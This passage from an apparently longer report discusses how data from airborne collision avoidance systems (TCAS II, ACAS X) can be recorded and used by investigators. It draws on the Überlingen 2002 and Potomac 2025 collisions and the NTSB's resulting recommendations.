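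The inputs take up little space. If a unit tracks 30 aircraft, the minimum capacity EUROCONTROL gives, and stores 50 bytes per aircraft every second, a ten-hour flight produces 54 MB. Storing the costs of each advisory for aircraft that cause an alert would add very little data and would let investigators check that their replay matches what happened on board.

### What ground stations can and cannot show

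During an RA, the aircraft sends a report whenever a suitable ground radar interrogates it. It also broadcasts a message every second if it has ACAS Xa or a newer TCAS II unit, or every eight seconds if it has an older TCAS II unit. Both messages carry a marker for 18 seconds after the RA ends, so a radar can receive a report of an RA that began and ended between two sweeps.

The order and timing of the advisories are less certain. Ground surveillance typically updates every 4 to 10 seconds, and the recorded time is when the radar received the report, not when the crew heard the alert. If the system strengthened an advisory within a few seconds, the radar might record only the stronger one. TCAS II and ACAS Xa also assign different meanings to the same bits of the message, so an analyst who assumes the wrong system will misread the advisory.

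EUROCONTROL recommends combining these messages with radar, flight data and crew reports. It also suggests asking what would have happened if the pilot had followed the RA correctly, if one aircraft had been unequipped, or if there had been no RA. EUROCONTROL's CAVEAT software can replay an encounter and simulate the aircraft's paths and cockpit instruments.

### Überlingen: an advisory and a contrary instruction

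The German investigation bureau (BFU) published its findings on the 2002 collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). According to SKYbrary's summary, *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, investigators recovered the flight data and voice recorders from both aircraft and had radar and radio recordings. They retrieved data from only the Tupolev's collision avoidance unit.

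The journalist David Learmount used the recorder timelines and control tapes to describe what happened on board the Tupolev. Counted from the controller's first instruction to descend, the sequence was:

| Seconds | Event on the Tupolev |
|---|---|
| 0 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly |
| Within 7 | The crew begins to descend without acknowledging the instruction |
| About 7 | The system issues "Climb" |
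| 14 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it |
| About 35 | The system issues "Increase climb", and the crew continues to descend |

The recordings show that the Boeing's crew followed their advisory. According to the accident archive BAAA, they received a TA at 21:34:42 and "Descend, descend" 14 seconds later. About two seconds after that, they switched off the autopilot, pushed the control column forward and reduced thrust. The vertical acceleration fell from about 1.0 g to 0.9 g. This initial response was prompt but gentler than the 0.25 g assumed for the standard response.

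The order of events is the most valuable part of this record because it shows that the Tupolev crew had already begun to descend on the controller's instruction when they received the RA to climb. Seven seconds later the controller repeated his instruction, which Learmount suggests may have confirmed their decision, though no recorder can prove what the pilots were thinking. A record of the advisories alone would have shown only that the crew flew in the opposite direction to the RA.

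The recordings also could not show why the crew might have thought it acceptable to continue. According to the Aviation Safety Network, one cause was that the rules and procedures on collision avoidance, from ICAO down to manufacturers and operators, were unstandardised, incomplete and partly contradictory. Investigators have to find that kind of cause in manuals and training records. Applicants therefore have good reason to archive the training material in force with each software version, although EASA's list of recorded data does not mention it.

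Some countries now show RAs to controllers automatically. Such a display might have kept the controller from repeating his instruction, but the alert could also have reached him too late. He spoke seven seconds after the RA, and radar updates every 4 to 10 seconds, with processing time on top of that.

The other aircraft's data cannot fully replace the memory missing from the Boeing's unit, because each unit tracks an encounter slightly differently. Investigators can still check the likely advisory against the specification when the system uses hand-written rules. For a future system that uses a neural network, they would need the exact inputs, because a small difference may change the advisory. EASA asks for crashworthy memory that keeps its data for long periods without power, along with the tools and documents needed to decode it. An applicant who relied on the unit's internal memory would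 risk losing the data needed to explain one aircraft's advisories.

### Washington: explaining the absence of an advisory

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) identified many safety issues in its report on the January 2025 collision, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), including limitations in the alerting and collision avoidance technology available to both aircraft. The army helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system (AVweb, *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*). The regional jet had TCAS II.

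In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the NTSB's presentation on aircraft systems, Wagner (2026) states that the jet's crew received a TA about 20 seconds before the collision. No RA followed, because TCAS II blocks all RAs below 900 feet above the ground in a descent and below 1,100 feet in a climb. The system worked as designed, and the limits were a compromise to reduce nuisance alerts.

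The crew heard "Traffic, traffic" and then nothing more from the system. EASA's objectives for explanations to end users apply to each *output* of the system, and silence is easy to overlook because it is not obviously an output. Yet silence after a TA can have very different causes:

| Why there was no RA | Data that would identify the cause |
|---|---|
| The aircraft was below the altitude limit | Height above ground, with a marker that the limit was active |
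| The crew had selected TA-only mode | Selected mode |
| A more urgent warning was active | Status of stall and ground-proximity warnings |
| The other aircraft reported no altitude | Replies received from its transponder |
| The unit could not track the other aircraft well enough | Track history and its uncertainty |
| The unit predicted a safe miss distance | Predicted positions at the closest point of approach |
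| ACAS X found waiting less costly than alerting | Costs of all the options, including no alert |
| The unit had failed | Results of its self-monitoring |

The current messages to the ground are little use here, because aircraft do not send TAs to ground stations and send an RA report only when there is an RA. A recorder that started with the first RA would have stored nothing at Washington. EASA's guidance avoids this problem by calling for recording the whole time the system is operating.

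A future unit could also record the RA it would have issued if the altitude limit had not applied, without showing it to the crew. An investigator could read this RA directly, whereas the NTSB had to run simulations to find out what other systems and settings would have done. Records from a whole fleet would also show how many extra alerts a lower limit would cause on ordinary approaches.

Wagner reports that in those simulations, ACAS Xa on the jet would have given the TA 8 seconds earlier, or about 28 seconds before the collision, but it has the same limits on RAs. Lowering those limits to 300 feet reduced the risk of an NMAC by more than 90 per cent. A development version of ACAS Xr on the helicopter reduced it by more than 50 per cent without any change to the jet's system. The presentation does not give the number of additional alerts the lower limits would cause, so the 90 per cent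 reduction alone does not justify them. Lower limits also raise a difficulty seen in the NASA trials, where helicopter pilots often refused "Descend" RAs close to the ground.

The recommendations reflect this uncertainty. In its letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) asks the agency to:

- require the appropriate variant of ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry TCAS, and retrofit it to existing ones;
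- evaluate whether ACAS Xa could issue TAs and RAs at lower altitudes, and require the change if it proves safe;
- require ACAS Xr on all rotorcraft in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest US airports, once the standard exists;
- add the traffic's clock position, relative altitude, range and vertical trend to the spoken TA;
- require traffic symbols that show which way the other aircraft is heading.

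The fourth recommendation would put more explanation into the alert. Wagner's example is "Traffic, two o'clock, high, two miles, descending", which takes about three seconds to say. There is usually time for that before an RA, and below the altitude limit the TA is the only alert the crew will get. But the information has to be accurate, and the bearing that TCAS II measures can occasionally be wrong by more than 30 degrees, or one hour on the clock. Positions broadcast by the other aircraft would make the callout more reliable.

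The NTSB also recommends that the FAA notify those involved in near collisions and RAs while the relevant data still exist. After an RA that ends safely, a recorder may overwrite the flight data before anyone asks for it, so an applicant could have the unit save a protected copy after every RA and after every TA below the altitude limit. The NTSB also asks the US Army to verify regularly that recorded flight data remain accurate. Investigators need accurate data for any replay because a false altitude will produce the same advisory on the ground as it did in the air, and the system's decision will look sound even though the input was wrong.
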